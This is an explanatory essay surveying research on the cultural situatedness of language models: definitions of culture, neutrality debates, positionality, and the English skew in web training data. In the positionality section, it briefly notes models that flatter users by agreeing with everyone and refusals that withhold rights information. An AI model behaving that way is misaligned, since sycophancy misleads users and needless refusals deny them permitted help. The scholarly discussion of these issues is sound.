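# The cultural and linguistic situation of language models: why none is neutral, and what global inclusion requires

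## What it means to call a language model culturally situated

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues. Its developers then train it further to answer requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. People use them to write letters, look up rules, translate, and ask about symptoms. Each of these tasks depends on judgements about what is polite, relevant and well written, which differ between communities. A model is culturally situated if the assumptions of particular people, places and times shape its answers, whether or not anyone intended that. Since about 2022, this has been an active research topic in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies language technology.

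### From text to answer

Developers begin by assembling a corpus, the text on which the model will train, largely by crawling the web and filtering the results. A separate program, the tokeniser, splits this text into tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. The model processes text as tokens, and commercial providers charge by the token. In the first and longest stage of training, the model receives a sequence of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that did come next gets a higher probability. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text in the manner of its corpus, but it does not yet reliably answer questions.

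During post-training, people or other models compare and score candidate answers, sometimes against written rules, and further training pushes the model towards answers that score well. The company that puts the model into a product usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before every conversation and normally hidden from the user. Within the conversation, the user's language, phrasing and earlier messages also affect the next answer.

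People make choices at each of these stages, and each stage starts from the results of the one before. Murray-Rust, Giaccardi and colleagues (2026), in *From Bias to Positionality*, describe the outcome as layers of sediment. They borrow the word "positionality" from feminist philosophy of knowledge, where it means the social and historical position from which a person speaks. They apply it to models while denying that models are people or have lived experience. They claim that a model's text comes "from somewhere", and that one can ask where.

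### What researchers mean by culture

Culture has no agreed definition. *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (2026) calls it an "essentially contested concept" and notes that anthropologists have proposed a great many definitions. Research on language models mostly uses three conceptions of culture.

In the simplest account, a culture is a set of facts and values that a group holds. Geert Hofstede defined culture as "the collective programming of the mind" that sets one group apart from another. His scheme for comparing countries, which is popular in this research, has six dimensions, including acceptance of hierarchy and comfort with ambiguity. This account appeals to researchers because they can put facts into a quiz and values into a questionnaire, then compare a model's answers with a country's. Mwesigwa (2025), in *Against 'softmaxing' culture*, objects that defining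 culture this way risks stereotyping the people described.

A second tradition treats culture as shared patterns of meaning. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz wrote of "webs of significance" that people spin and live in, and asked for "thick description" of them. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024), a survey, contrasts this with thin description, which is an outsider's report that people of type X do Y. A thick description includes those people's own account of the situation and of why they do Y. *Survey of Cultural Awareness in Language Models* (Pawar, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of voting, whose meaning depends on whether it happens in a democracy or an autocracy.

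The third conception locates culture in how people interact. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) traces it to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who held that people perform and negotiate social meanings in everyday encounters. *Culture is Not Trivia* (Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman, 2025) gives the fullest version for NLP, drawing on sociolinguistics. In one of its examples, calling a fizzy drink "pop" can mark an American speaker as Midwestern. People also know that Midwesterners say "pop", and that shared knowledge is itself part of culture and turns a speech pattern into a stereotype. Mwesigwa likewise wants researchers to ask "when is culture?" instead of starting with "what is culture?", meaning they should ask in which relations and situations a cultural difference comes to matter.

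These conceptions require very different things of a model. A model could satisfy the first by memorising enough, but not the third, because the right behaviour depends on who is talking to whom, and for what purpose. Culture can be defined broadly enough to cover all three, as learned, shared and contested patterns of meaning and practice.

To study culture in experiments, researchers need a measurable stand-in for it, called a cultural proxy. They mostly use nations and languages. Adilazuarda and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found none that explicitly defined culture. Region was the proxy in 37 of them, language in 35, and both together in 17.

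Country and language are the usual proxies for culture, and both are imprecise. National borders are political, and culture varies within them. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, in *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (2025), point out that tofu pudding is typically sweet in the south of China and salty in the north. Speakers of one language can also belong to different cultures. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) observes that a medical question in Spanish might come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires, who differ in their health beliefs, clinical norms and available resources. Conversely, the Nordic countries have a fairly homogeneous culture but several languages. People also belong to several cultures at once, by religion, profession, class and region, and draw on different ones in different situations.

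Of the 57 papers that Zhou and colleagues surveyed, 36% used nationality as a proxy for culture, and 28% conceded in their limitations sections that their proxies were too coarse to capture variation within a group. Researchers still use such proxies partly because they have few alternatives. A prompt is always in some language, but it usually doesn't mention the user's health system or local guidelines. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) sensibly recommends reading proxies as "partial windows". A finding about "Korean culture", for example, is often about prompts in Korean or survey answers from residents of South Korea, and it is worth checking which.

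### Three senses of "culturally neutral"

People who call a model neutral, or complain that it isn't, can mean at least three things. They may mean that it contains no group's values, that it gives everyone the same answer, or that it works equally well for everyone. A model can easily be neutral in one of these senses but not another, and much of the confusion in this debate comes from switching between them.

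Giving everyone the same answer can serve some users badly. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) audits how chatbots answer legal and administrative questions that name no country, so that the chatbot has to supply some country's framework. If a chatbot always supplied the same country's framework, a tenant in Lagos and a tenant in Lyon who asked about a withheld deposit would get the same advice, and it would be useless to at least one of them. To serve both, the chatbot would have to ask where the tenant lives or give different answers in different places. Zhou and colleagues draw this conclusion for the whole field, arguing that a system with one output for all cultural contexts is not good enough.

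Giving every user the same answer can serve some worse than others, depending on the task. Pawar and colleagues count hate-speech detection among the tasks that depend on cultural context, since norms about what is hateful vary, and mathematical reasoning among those that do not.

A model also cannot serve everyone equally well while containing no values. To help office workers in many countries, it must encode many values, because it needs to represent what people expect in each kind of office and have some rule for when to apply which expectations.

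A system can favor some languages over others even when nobody has built knowledge of any language into it. The linguist Emily Bender made this point before modern language models existed, in *Linguistically Naïve != Language Independent* (Bender, 2009). One example was n-gram models, which predict a word by counting which short sequences of words occur in a corpus. Nobody writes any grammar into them, yet they suit English unusually well because English words have few forms and keep a fairly fixed order. In a language with rich endings, each verb has many forms, most of them rare, so the model has little data on each one. Bender's other example was a program for splitting words into their meaningful parts, which its makers intended for any language. It beat the best systems from a 2006 competition on Turkish and Finnish, but scored only 66.2 and 66.5 on those languages, against 79.4 on English.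 Bender granted that some gaps between languages don't come from bias in the system. Programs that turn letters into sounds, for instance, do worse on English than on German or Dutch because English spelling is a poor guide to pronunciation. The examples concern grammar, but the same reasoning applies to values, since deliberately leaving assumptions out of a system does not make it free of them.

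A model's default output, which it produces when the prompt specifies no culture, can be closer to its output for some cultures than for others. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors elicited by prompts that named no culture with those elicited by prompts naming the United States, Japan, China, India or Brazil. For time, the default was closer to the American version than to the Indian or Brazilian ones. For death, it was closer to the American version than to the Chinese or Indian ones. There was no significant difference for family, and for success the default was closer to the Japanese version than to the American one. *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (2026) ran a similar comparison on street-view images, using three frontier models and seven regional framings, and found that the "neutral" descriptions were closer to the framings associated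 with Europe and North America. Both studies compare a model's outputs with each other, so they show which of the model's cultural portrayals the default resembles, but not whether those portrayals are accurate.

Whether any model could be free of every group's values is a philosophical question that needs its own argument. The other two senses can be tested by observation.

### Four ways in which cultures differ, and one email

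*Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (Hershcovich, Frank and colleagues, 2022) provides the most widely used classification of cultural differences. It divides them into four categories, which are linguistic form and style, common ground, "aboutness" (what people think worth talking about), and objectives or values.

A single request can involve all four. Suppose an employee at a company in Seoul asks a model to draft an email to their department head requesting a week's leave. *Culture is Everywhere* (Oh, Cha and colleagues, 2025) reports that emails to superiors in Korean professional life often open with a seasonal greeting or a remark about the weather. A draft modelled on a brisk American office email would have a salutation, the dates, the request and a thank-you. The department head could find it curt even though it contained no errors.

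Differences in form and style are the most visible. Korean has elaborate honorifics that reflect social rank, so the draft has to keep the right level throughout, and people notice mistakes. Oh and colleagues reproduce a Korean forum post by a user who had thought of ChatGPT as an assistant and addressed it informally, and who was "a bit offended" when it began to reply informally too. Hershcovich and colleagues note that a Polish speaker can politely offer help with an imperative, which would sound rude in English.

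Common ground is what writer and reader can both take for granted. The department head reads a line about the early cold as a courtesy because both parties know the custom, but a reader who doesn't know it may wonder what the cold has to do with the leave. The drafter also needs to know who outranks whom, which can be hard to tell from Korean text because sentences often omit their subject and terms of address carry their own social meanings.

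Culture also shapes aboutness, meaning what people consider worth mentioning, as the season is in this email. Hershcovich and colleagues illustrate this with beer reviews, which mean little where nobody drinks beer but were for years a standard source of data for programs that detect whether a text is favourable.

What people want from an email depends on their values. A tool designed for people who want emails to waste no time will shorten drafts by cutting the greeting, but the greeting has a purpose for people who think an email should also acknowledge the relationship. Hershcovich and colleagues make the same point about automatic summarisation, where researchers adopted brevity as the goal and so made an assumption about what readers want.

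The four categories overlap, as Hershcovich and colleagues admit, and the greeting could fit any of them. Oh and colleagues use the email as an illustration and don't count how many Korean emails begin this way. Customs presumably differ between an old conglomerate and a start-up. Starting everything written in Korean with the weather wouldn't help either, because a formal remark on the season would also be odd in a text message to a friend.

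### How the question arose in NLP

In 2009, Bender challenged the claim that machine-learning systems were "language-independent." Developers promoted their systems this way because the systems contained no rules about any particular language and so, they argued, would need only new data to work in another one. Bender checked the 119 long papers from a leading 2008 conference. Sixteen explicitly claimed that their methods would carry over to other languages, and seven of those had tested more than one language. English accounted for 63% of the single-language studies, which often did not state that English was the language studied.

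Bender (2011), in *On Achieving and Evaluating Language-Independence in NLP*, made the complaint more precise. A method "applies" to another language if the software merely runs, but it is truly language-independent only if it works equally well, or nearly so, across languages. This is the third sense of neutrality, applied to languages instead of cultures. The paper also told researchers to name the language they study, "even if it's English", but this advice caught on only in 2019, as the "Bender Rule". Bender's essay in The Gradient that year, *High Resource Languages vs Low Resource Languages*, helps explain why the advice was still needed. By one count, English figured in 87% of the papers at the field's main conference in 2004 and 90% in 2016.

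Knowing that a model uses English or Spanish is not enough to know whose English or Spanish it uses. Hershcovich and colleagues argued in 2022 that technology has to accommodate its users' cultures as well as their languages, and much of the later literature builds on their scheme. That literature has grown quickly. NAACL, a regional conference of the field's main association, made "NLP in a Multicultural World" its special theme for 2025 (*Second Call for Main Conference Papers*). For *CultureMINE*, Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues (2026) searched the field's main archive in March 2026 and found more than 700 papers from the previous two years that matched "culture" or "cultural". A keyword search also catches papers that merely use the word, but their closer reading covered more than 375 papers, over half of them from 2025.

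Definitions of culture have not kept up with the growing number of cultural datasets. Chakraborty and colleagues found that dataset builders draw on social-science surveys and theories less often than on other sources, and still rely heavily on coarse proxies for culture.

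## Can a language model be culturally neutral?

Researchers who deny that a language model can be culturally neutral seldom set out their whole argument in one place. Its steps are roughly these:

1. To use language successfully, people need shared background knowledge that goes well beyond grammar.
2. That background differs between communities.
3. A request leaves many things open, and any answer has to settle them.
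4. A model settles them according to its training and instructions, which come from particular people.
5. So a model's answers will fit the background of some communities better than that of others.

### What people need to know beyond grammar

The linguist John Gumperz used the term "communicative competence" for the knowledge people need to start a conversation and keep it going. Zhou and colleagues, who apply the idea to NLP, stress that grammar is only part of it. In the introduction to *Discourse Strategies*, Gumperz (1982) pointed out that people first have to work out what kind of conversation they are in, such as passing the time, swapping stories or discussing an issue in detail. They then respond to what they think the speaker intends, which may differ from the literal meaning. Someone who asks "Do you know when the pharmacy closes?" wants to hear a time, not "yes". Even the meaning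 of a single word depends on the occasion. In an example that Zhou and colleagues use, "bird" brings a robin or a sparrow to mind during a test, but a turkey at an American Thanksgiving dinner.

Tannen (2005), in *Interactional Sociolinguistics as a resource for Intercultural Pragmatics*, retells a case in which Gumperz traced a workplace dispute partly to the pitch of one word. The staff cafeteria at a British airport had hired servers from India and Pakistan for the first time. Supervisors and customers called them surly, and the servers complained of discrimination. Gumperz recorded the exchanges at the counter. When a customer chose meat, the server offered gravy by saying just "gravy". British servers said it with rising pitch, which customers heard as a question, but the South Asian servers said it with falling pitch, which British customers heard as something like "take it or leave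 it".

When Gumperz played the tapes back, the British staff took them as proof of rudeness. The South Asian staff thought their colleagues were blaming them for saying what everyone else said. They understood the complaint only after a supervisor and their English teacher explained the difference in pitch. The supervisors learned that speakers of South Asian languages normally ask such a question with a falling pitch. The American public broadcaster KPBS, in *sometimes getting along comes down to how you say* (2014), remarked that neither side was "plainly wrong". Tannen accepts that power and outright discrimination also affect such encounters. Still, the people at that counter misunderstood each other even though they all spoke English, used the same word and meant the same offer.

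A server can't solve this by saying the word neutrally, because a spoken word always has some pitch, and even a flat pitch would give listeners some impression. Similarly, a written answer always has some length, order and level of formality, and takes some things as known.

A model can assume less by asking questions. A chatbot that asks which country a tenant lives in will give better advice about the deposit. But it can't ask about everything, and its training affects which questions it asks. It may ask for the country but not whether the landlord is the tenant's uncle, which in some families would matter more than the lease.

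Picking among conventions at random would do little to make a model neutral, because somebody would still have to decide which options to include and how probable each should be. Most of the human data available for training also comes from a very homogeneous set of people who are unrepresentative of the world's population, according to Natale, Biggio and Arora (2025) in *Global AI cultures*.

### Haraway and the view from nowhere

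The philosophical support for this argument comes largely from feminist work on scientific knowledge. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) attacked what she called the "god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". She objected that people whose own position passes for normal can present their view as fact, which makes everyone else's view seem like a suspect "perspective".

Haraway developed the point with examples of vision. A dog's eye has few cells for color, an insect's eye is compound, and a satellite camera turns signals into pictures by a procedure that engineers chose. Each gives real information about the world by selecting and translating. Haraway explicitly included instruments and said that the "embodiment" she had in mind need not be organic. This makes it easier to justify applying her argument to language models, although she wrote decades before the present kind existed.

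Haraway wanted faithful accounts of a real world, and she rejected the relativist idea that all views are equally good. She called relativism another "god trick", a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally. In her account, objectivity comes from partial views whose holders say where they stand, so that others can hold them accountable. Her argument leaves open whether some norms hold in every culture.

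Standpoint theory, associated with the philosopher Sandra Harding and the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins, adds that people in subordinate positions can often see things that dominant groups miss. Murray-Rust and colleagues repeat a story from Collins about a child who sees a statue of a man beating a lion. The child objects that everybody knows a man can't whip a lion, and the mother replies that a man made the statue. Harding concluded that investigators should examine their own background beliefs along with their subject. Haraway agreed that there are good reasons to prefer the view from below, but warned that it isn't "innocent" and needs criticism too.

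All this makes a strong case that every observation, whether by a person or an instrument, is made from a particular position. People in different positions can still agree on some questions, just as two people on opposite sides of a room see different things but can agree on the number of chairs.

### Three conclusions of very different strength

Every model has a cultural origin, but this is the weakest conclusion people draw from the argument, and it establishes little. A pocket calculator also has a cultural origin, because somebody chose base ten and decided what to print on the keys, yet its sums are correct in every country.

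No single answer to a task suits everyone when people judge success by different standards. For example, Oh and colleagues cite research in which annotators from the United States, Britain, Australia, Singapore and South Africa, all countries where English is widely used, disagreed significantly about what counts as hateful. A moderation system that has to label each post as hateful or not can't agree with all of them.

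Different standards can still overlap, however. An email with a short courteous opening might be acceptable to a department head in Seoul and to one in Chicago, even if neither would have written it that way. A single answer can satisfy different standards unless they conflict, and how often they do has to be checked task by task.

Oh and colleagues write that any decision in an evaluation, however technical, can carry cultural assumptions. This comes close to the boldest conclusion, that no task is free of culture, but it is weaker because it allows that some decisions carry no such assumptions. They recommend examining every choice, which is good advice even if many are harmless. They also cite an estimate that 28% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, require culturally sensitive knowledge, which would leave 72% that don't.

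Machine-checked proofs are a counterexample to the strongest version of the claim that cultural neutrality is impossible. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms by fixed rules. It gives the same result for a proof that there are infinitely many primes in Lagos as in Lima. Mathematicians do disagree about axioms, and some reject the rule that every statement is either true or false. But they can still agree that a theorem follows if one accepts that rule, which is all the checker establishes.

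Culture affects what surrounds a mathematical proof, including which theorems people think are worth proving and what schooling an explanation for students assumes. The meaning of a request can also depend on convention. In Britain "1.234" is a little more than one, while in Germany it is usually more than a thousand. A model asked to double it must identify the intended convention, and then only one answer is right.

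The five-step argument shows that a model can't be neutral when a request leaves something open, communities would settle it differently, and the difference affects whether the answer is good. This covers much of what people ask models to do, including most writing and advice, but the argument doesn't show that every task is culturally loaded. Many tasks are mixed, including the proof with its explanation.

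### Is the claim trivial?

The claim that language models come from somewhere is uninformative, because everything people make comes from somewhere.

The objection fails against the claim about conflicting standards, because that claim rules out a single default that serves everybody, which people might otherwise try to build. Specific versions of the claim can also turn out to be false. In the study of metaphors described earlier, the default leaned towards the American version on some topics but not on others, which nobody could have known from the general truth that models come from somewhere. Likewise, everybody in the airport cafeteria presumably knew that people from different countries speak differently, but it took recordings to find out that the pitch of one word was causing trouble.

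There is also a practical reason to keep making the point. Murray-Rust and colleagues describe models as having a "credibility excess", meaning that people believe them more than they should. If users take a model's default for the ordinary way to do something, it is worth reminding them where that default came from, even if its origins are well known.

### The view from everywhere

A more interesting objection is that a model has learned from so many people that it doesn't represent any one of them in particular. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, develops this idea from the political philosophy of John Rawls, who asked readers to imagine people choosing the principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own class, race, gender, talents or religion. They couldn't favor their own group because they wouldn't know which group it was. Critics replied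 that real people can't forget who they are. Neuman suggests that a language model might reach impartiality by accumulating representations of a great many identities instead of removing them. Neuman calls the result a "view from everywhere", in contrast to the philosopher Thomas Nagel's "view from nowhere".

The idea that a language model can be neutral has some merit, because a model lacks the personal stakes and background of a human adviser. Landlords and tenants both stand to gain or lose from rent control, but an ordinary chatbot doesn't. It has no inheritance, skin color or childhood, and it won't be worse off if taxes rise.

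But having no stake in a question doesn't mean having no assumptions about it, and Neuman concedes most of the objections a critic would raise. Affluent, literate and well-connected people produce more documents than others. Marginalized groups often appear in descriptions written by outsiders. A text's influence also depends on how often it is repeated, on its quality and on later training, so the corpus is not a count of "equally weighted votes".

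Neuman also lists four ways a model could come to sound impartial. It might really reason as Rawls recommended. It might produce a compromise between the positions in its corpus, or reproduce the norms of educated, English-language institutions. Or its post-training might have rewarded talk of fairness and inclusion. All four could lead to much the same prose, so a reader can't tell from the text which one is responsible.

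Neuman therefore proposes experiments in which a model makes a policy choice with no assigned identity, then with a particular identity, and then behind a veil, without knowing which position it will occupy. Researchers would also describe invented peoples, the Orins, Belans and Taves, with stated populations, incomes and health. If the model's choice changes when familiar labels replace the invented names and everything else stays the same, it is responding to the labels. Another test would make a historically dominant group the poorest, to see whether the model correctly identifies who is worst off. Neuman presents this as a research program and gives no results.

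*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) offers some related evidence. It compared models' moral judgments across prompt languages and found that the judgments diverged, although the reasoning drew on largely the same ethical frameworks. Reasoning in Hindi put the most weight on duty, which fits earlier research on South Asia, but overall the prompt language did not consistently reproduce its speakers' outlook. The models therefore provided neither an integrated view from everywhere, which ought to give the same verdict on the same dilemma in Hindi and in Spanish, nor a faithful collection of local views, which ought to match each community. If, as Neuman could reply, writing in Hindi already gives the model a location, then no user would ever receive the view from everywhere, because every prompt is in some language.

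A deeper problem is that adding up perspectives requires deciding how much weight each one gets. Suppose one community is a village of 500 people and another is a country of 50 million. Counting each person equally gives the village almost no influence on the total, while counting each community equally gives a villager 100,000 times the influence of someone in the country. Neuman asks whether to weight voices by population, vulnerability, expertise or past exclusion, and admits that there is "no neutral answer", which seems to me a decisive concession.

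Even a chooser with no identity would need further assumptions. Neuman notes that the economist John Harsanyi used a device much like Rawls's and got a different result. Suppose one policy gives three people incomes of 10, 50 and 60, and another gives them 25, 30 and 35. If income stands in for welfare, Harsanyi's chooser, who has an equal chance of being any of the three, picks the first policy because its average is 40 rather than 30. Rawls's principle favors the second because its worst-off person has 25 rather than 10. Neither chooser knows who they will be, but they disagree because they treat risk differently.

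Haraway rejected the general strategy in 1988, when she warned against wholes built by "summing and subsuming parts". Neuman himself makes only modest recommendations. He would use models as advisers that compare perspectives, and let the people affected correct how a model represents them. He adds that a government can't consult a community by asking a model what the community's members would say.

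### Listing several answers

Giving several answers and letting the user choose often helps a model avoid taking sides, but it doesn't make the model fully neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, call this approach "reasonable pluralism", a term they take from Rawls. Somebody still has to decide which views are reasonable enough to include, and no answer has room for all of them. Giving each view equal space can also make a weak one look stronger than it is.

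Somebody also has to decide which questions should get a list of viewpoints. Fisher and colleagues wrote questions based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights and judged that a model should answer them directly. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a range of viewpoints 68.8% of the time. Both models are long out of date, but their responses illustrate the difficulty. A direct answer treats these rights as settled, whereas a list of viewpoints treats them as open to debate, and many people would object to one or the other. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that their choices of the desired response were subjective and that their questions centered on the United States.

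For many everyday requests, a list of options leaves the user to solve the problem. The employee in Seoul who wants a week's leave can send only one email. Someone who grew up with the conventions could pick the best of four drafts, but a foreigner who joined the company last month might not know which one to send, and may have asked for that reason.

### Is neutrality worth approximating?

Fisher and colleagues agree that complete neutrality is impossible, at least in politics. Neutrality favors certain values, such as tolerance and civility. The moderate midpoint between left and right is itself a political position. Doing nothing tends to help whichever side is stronger. Neutrality is also hard to verify, because nobody can foresee all the consequences of an action or be sure of the intentions behind it.

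They still think neutrality is worth pursuing and quote the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that it "can be a matter of degree". They propose eight ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a model can refuse, respond without answering directly, list the reasonable views, or take a side and say so. A whole system can treat all users alike, adapt to each user's leanings, or come with published information about its biases. A society can also have many systems with different leanings, much as it has many newspapers.

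Each of these has a drawback. A refusal, for example, might keep members of a minority from learning their rights. A label doesn't stop a biased answer from influencing people who have read the label.

Two of the proposals conflict. "Uniform neutrality" requires a system to give approximately the same answer to a question whatever it knows about the user. Under "reflective neutrality", each user gets a version of the system that shares that user's bias. Fisher and colleagues count both as approximations of neutrality and explicitly contrast them. A system that gets closer to one will usually move away from the other, so calling it "more neutral" means little without specifying what should stay the same, and for whom.

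With that specified, it is useful to think of neutrality as a matter of degree. On a question that divides two parties, we can check whether a model describes both positions accurately and applies the same standards to each, and a developer that promises even-handedness can improve on these measures. This is harder for culture, because there is no agreed list of parties and many cultural differences are differences of manner, with no opposing positions to balance. For example, some people open a message with the weather and others with the request, and it is not obvious what a midpoint would be or whether anyone would want it.

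Fisher and colleagues also mention a narrower ideal, neutrality of justification, which forbids basing political principles on the superiority of one conception of the good life. They say it may be achievable for people who accept that it rests on values such as tolerance. That seems right, though it is neutrality among people who already agree on something.

### From "bias" to "positionality"

Murray-Rust and colleagues object to the word "bias" because it describes a model's failings as departures from neutrality, which is odd if a model can't be neutral. A bias is a deviation from a standard, so the word always implies one. For a program that screens job applicants, the law sets a standard, and auditors can compare how the program treats different groups. When someone asks a model for a poem about their mother, there is no decision to audit and no correct poem to compare the result with,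 and the poem may even be good because it deviates strongly from the average.

Murray-Rust and colleagues give the example of websites that require real names. Asking whether a name checker is biased against certain groups assumes that there is a settled fact about what a real name is. The website has taken a position on what counts as a real name, and the more important argument is about that position. Researchers are often vague about their standards. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite a review of 189 papers on bias in AI, 82% of which gave no working definition of bias. Neuman, whose "view from everywhere" they reject, agrees with them here and warns that calling a model's talk of rights and inclusion "unbiased" would make one historical morality the baseline for judging all the others.

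They instead ask what position a model's text comes from. In feminist theory, a position is a place to speak from, and nobody can speak without one. It depends on the subject and the audience, and it develops in dialogue. People who state their position also take responsibility for it, which exposes them to challenge. Models do poorly here because developers disclose little about their systems' positions and often describe the systems as having none.

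Murray-Rust and colleagues then go through a language model layer by layer, separating the position of the people who made each layer, the behavior those people intended, and what actually happens. The table gives a simplified version.

| Layer | The people involved | What they intend | What can actually happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world of texts | Countless authors, most of whom never thought about models | Whatever each text was for | Fact, satire, lies and fiction end up side by side |
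| Corpus | Builders of crawlers, filters and tokenisers | Rules about what to include | Filters remove text that their makers meant to keep |
| Post-training | Raters, safety teams and developers | Written principles for good answers | The model breaks the principles or flatters the user |
| System prompt | Product teams and their clients | An identity, a style and some limits, usually secret | Older leanings persist beneath the assigned persona |
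| Application | Interface designers and subject experts | Cues about how to read the answers | A confident presentation makes people rely on answers, right or wrong |
| Conversation | The user | A task, or a role for the model to play | The model drifts from the role, or the user breaks its limits |

The separation matters because good intentions at one layer don't guarantee a good result. A filter intended to remove harmful content from C4, a large web corpus, also removed African-American English and text relating to LGBTQ people. Finding this required examining the corpus, since even a full account of who its makers were and what they wanted would not have revealed it.

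Murray-Rust and colleagues name two ways the layers fail. In a "rupture", material from a lower layer breaks through, as when a model reports satire as fact or reproduces a passage from its training text. In a "collapse", readers can no longer tell what position lies behind an answer, for example because the model flatters users by agreeing with everyone. They also notice that existing statements about people's positions mostly concern those with little power, such as raters and users. The companies that sell the models make general claims about their values instead.

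The term "positionality" helps with open-ended uses where nobody can supply a standard, but often it would be enough to say what the bias is relative to. The metaphor study did this without new vocabulary by comparing a model's default with its answers for named countries. Murray-Rust and colleagues cite an audit in which the framing of the conversation explained about 90% of the variance in models' answers to a political questionnaire. If so much depends on framing, it may be better to speak of the position of a particular system in a particular conversation than of a model's position in general. They would probably accept this, since they describe a model's position as composite and shifting, but defining the position this way makes it much harder to write down and publish.

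### A speaker with no life

The most natural objection to this is that a model can't have a position. People's positions come from their lives. Someone who has been evicted knows things about housing that a reader of eviction statistics may not. People can also answer for what they say by defending it, apologizing or changing their minds, and they lose credibility if they refuse. A model has no life experience to draw on and can't answer for what it says in this way.

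Murray-Rust and colleagues accept nearly all of this. They write that models "have only read", and they deny that models are accountable speakers. But they reply that people respond to the text as if someone were speaking, and often trust it too much. Standpoint theory has mostly served to explain why listeners give marginalized people too little credibility, but they use it to ask why people give models too much. They think this doesn't require believing that a model is a speaker. They also worry about applying a concept that marginalized people built for themselves to corporate machinery, and they defend doing so on the grounds that they use it as a diagnostic tool.

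I think this reply half succeeds. It justifies asking where a model's text comes from, a question about corpora, raters and prompts that doesn't assume the model has an inner life. It does less for accountability, which was a large part of Haraway's point. She wanted people to say where they stand so that others could hold them responsible. A model can't be held responsible, so the people who build and deploy it must be. Murray-Rust and colleagues admit that this is difficult when each team builds on the work of earlier teams and can't fully predict the result.

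Talk of a model's position may make the difficulty worse by drawing attention away from the developer and toward the model. A tenant who receives advice based on the wrong country's law can reasonably ask the developer why the chatbot assumed that country. If the tenant asks the chatbot instead, it may produce a fluent paragraph about its own positionality, but the same training and instructions that produced the bad advice will have produced that paragraph too.

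## How training text and its encoding favour some languages

Many developers of language models start with text from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly downloads a large sample of the web and publishes it for free. Its October 2026 release contains 2.16 billion pages. Developers sort such pages by language, discard many, and add material such as books and computer code. A tokeniser then converts the resulting text into numbers. Each of these steps serves some languages better than others, mostly as a side effect of decisions made for other reasons.

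### Pages and speakers

English accounted for 40.6% of the pages in Common Crawl's July 2026 release, according to *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026). *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of pages in an earlier crawl with its share of the world's speakers. The last column of the table divides the share of pages by the share of speakers, so a value above 1 means that a language has a larger share of the pages than of the speakers.

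| Language | Share of crawled pages (%) | Share of speakers (%) | Pages relative to speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1 | 18.5 | 2.3 |
| Russian | 6.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| German | 5.7 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Japanese | 5.6 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| Chinese | 5.6 | 14.3 | 0.4 |
| French | 4.4 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Spanish | 4.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 |
| Arabic | 0.7 | 4.1 | 0.2 |

English has by far the most pages, but German and Japanese have more per speaker. German has about 21 times as many pages per speaker as Arabic. Persian has far fewer speakers than Arabic, yet it had slightly more pages in the July 2026 release (0.70% against 0.65%). Wealth and schooling presumably explain some of this, as does where people write, since crawlers can't collect what they post in messaging apps.

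The gap is much wider for some languages with little presence online. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark covering 30 languages, reports that Polish has 40 million speakers and accounts for 2.04% of crawled pages. Assamese, spoken in north-eastern India, has 23.6 million speakers and accounts for 0.004%, which would be about 86,000 pages in a release the size of October's. Polish therefore has about 300 times as many pages per speaker. Part of this gap may be a measurement error, because the software that identifies languages probably undercounts pages in several languages that use non-Latin scripts.

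English may also make up a larger share of Common Crawl than of the web as a whole. *WWW State of Multilingualism*, by OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, estimates that only about 20% of web pages are in English. Estimates differ partly because many sites exist in several languages. OBDILCI estimates that 15% of websites are multilingual, with five languages each on average, so 100 websites have about 160 language versions. A survey that recorded one language per site would miss 60 of them. For training a model, however, the crawl matters more than the web. Common Crawl acknowledges that its data has "always been biased towards English content" and has begun projects to widen its coverage with help from speakers of other languages.

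The ready-made datasets that developers share lean further towards English. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* found that English-only datasets made up 57.4% of the volume on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and 79.4% of all downloads to date. In November 2025, their share of downloads was 67.6%. Datasets combining English with other languages had 20.1% that month, compared with 11.8% over the site's whole history. Developers seem to be using more multilingual data now, though mostly in collections that include English.

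### Sorting pages by language

To build a corpus in Assamese, developers must find the Assamese pages among billions of others. They use a language detector, a program that guesses the language of a text. *CommonLID* (Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues, 2026) tested eight popular detectors on lines from real web pages that native speakers had labelled, in 109 languages. It scored each detector from 0 to 100 on F1, a measure that is high only if the detector finds most of the lines in a language and is usually right when it names that language.

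GlotLID, the detector with the widest coverage, scored 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web lines, counting only languages it covers. CLD2, which Common Crawl uses for its statistics, scored 79.3 on the languages it covers but 49.5 over the whole test, because a detector gets zero for any language it doesn't cover. CLD2 distinguishes about 160 languages, so Common Crawl's published language shares can't include the thousands of others.

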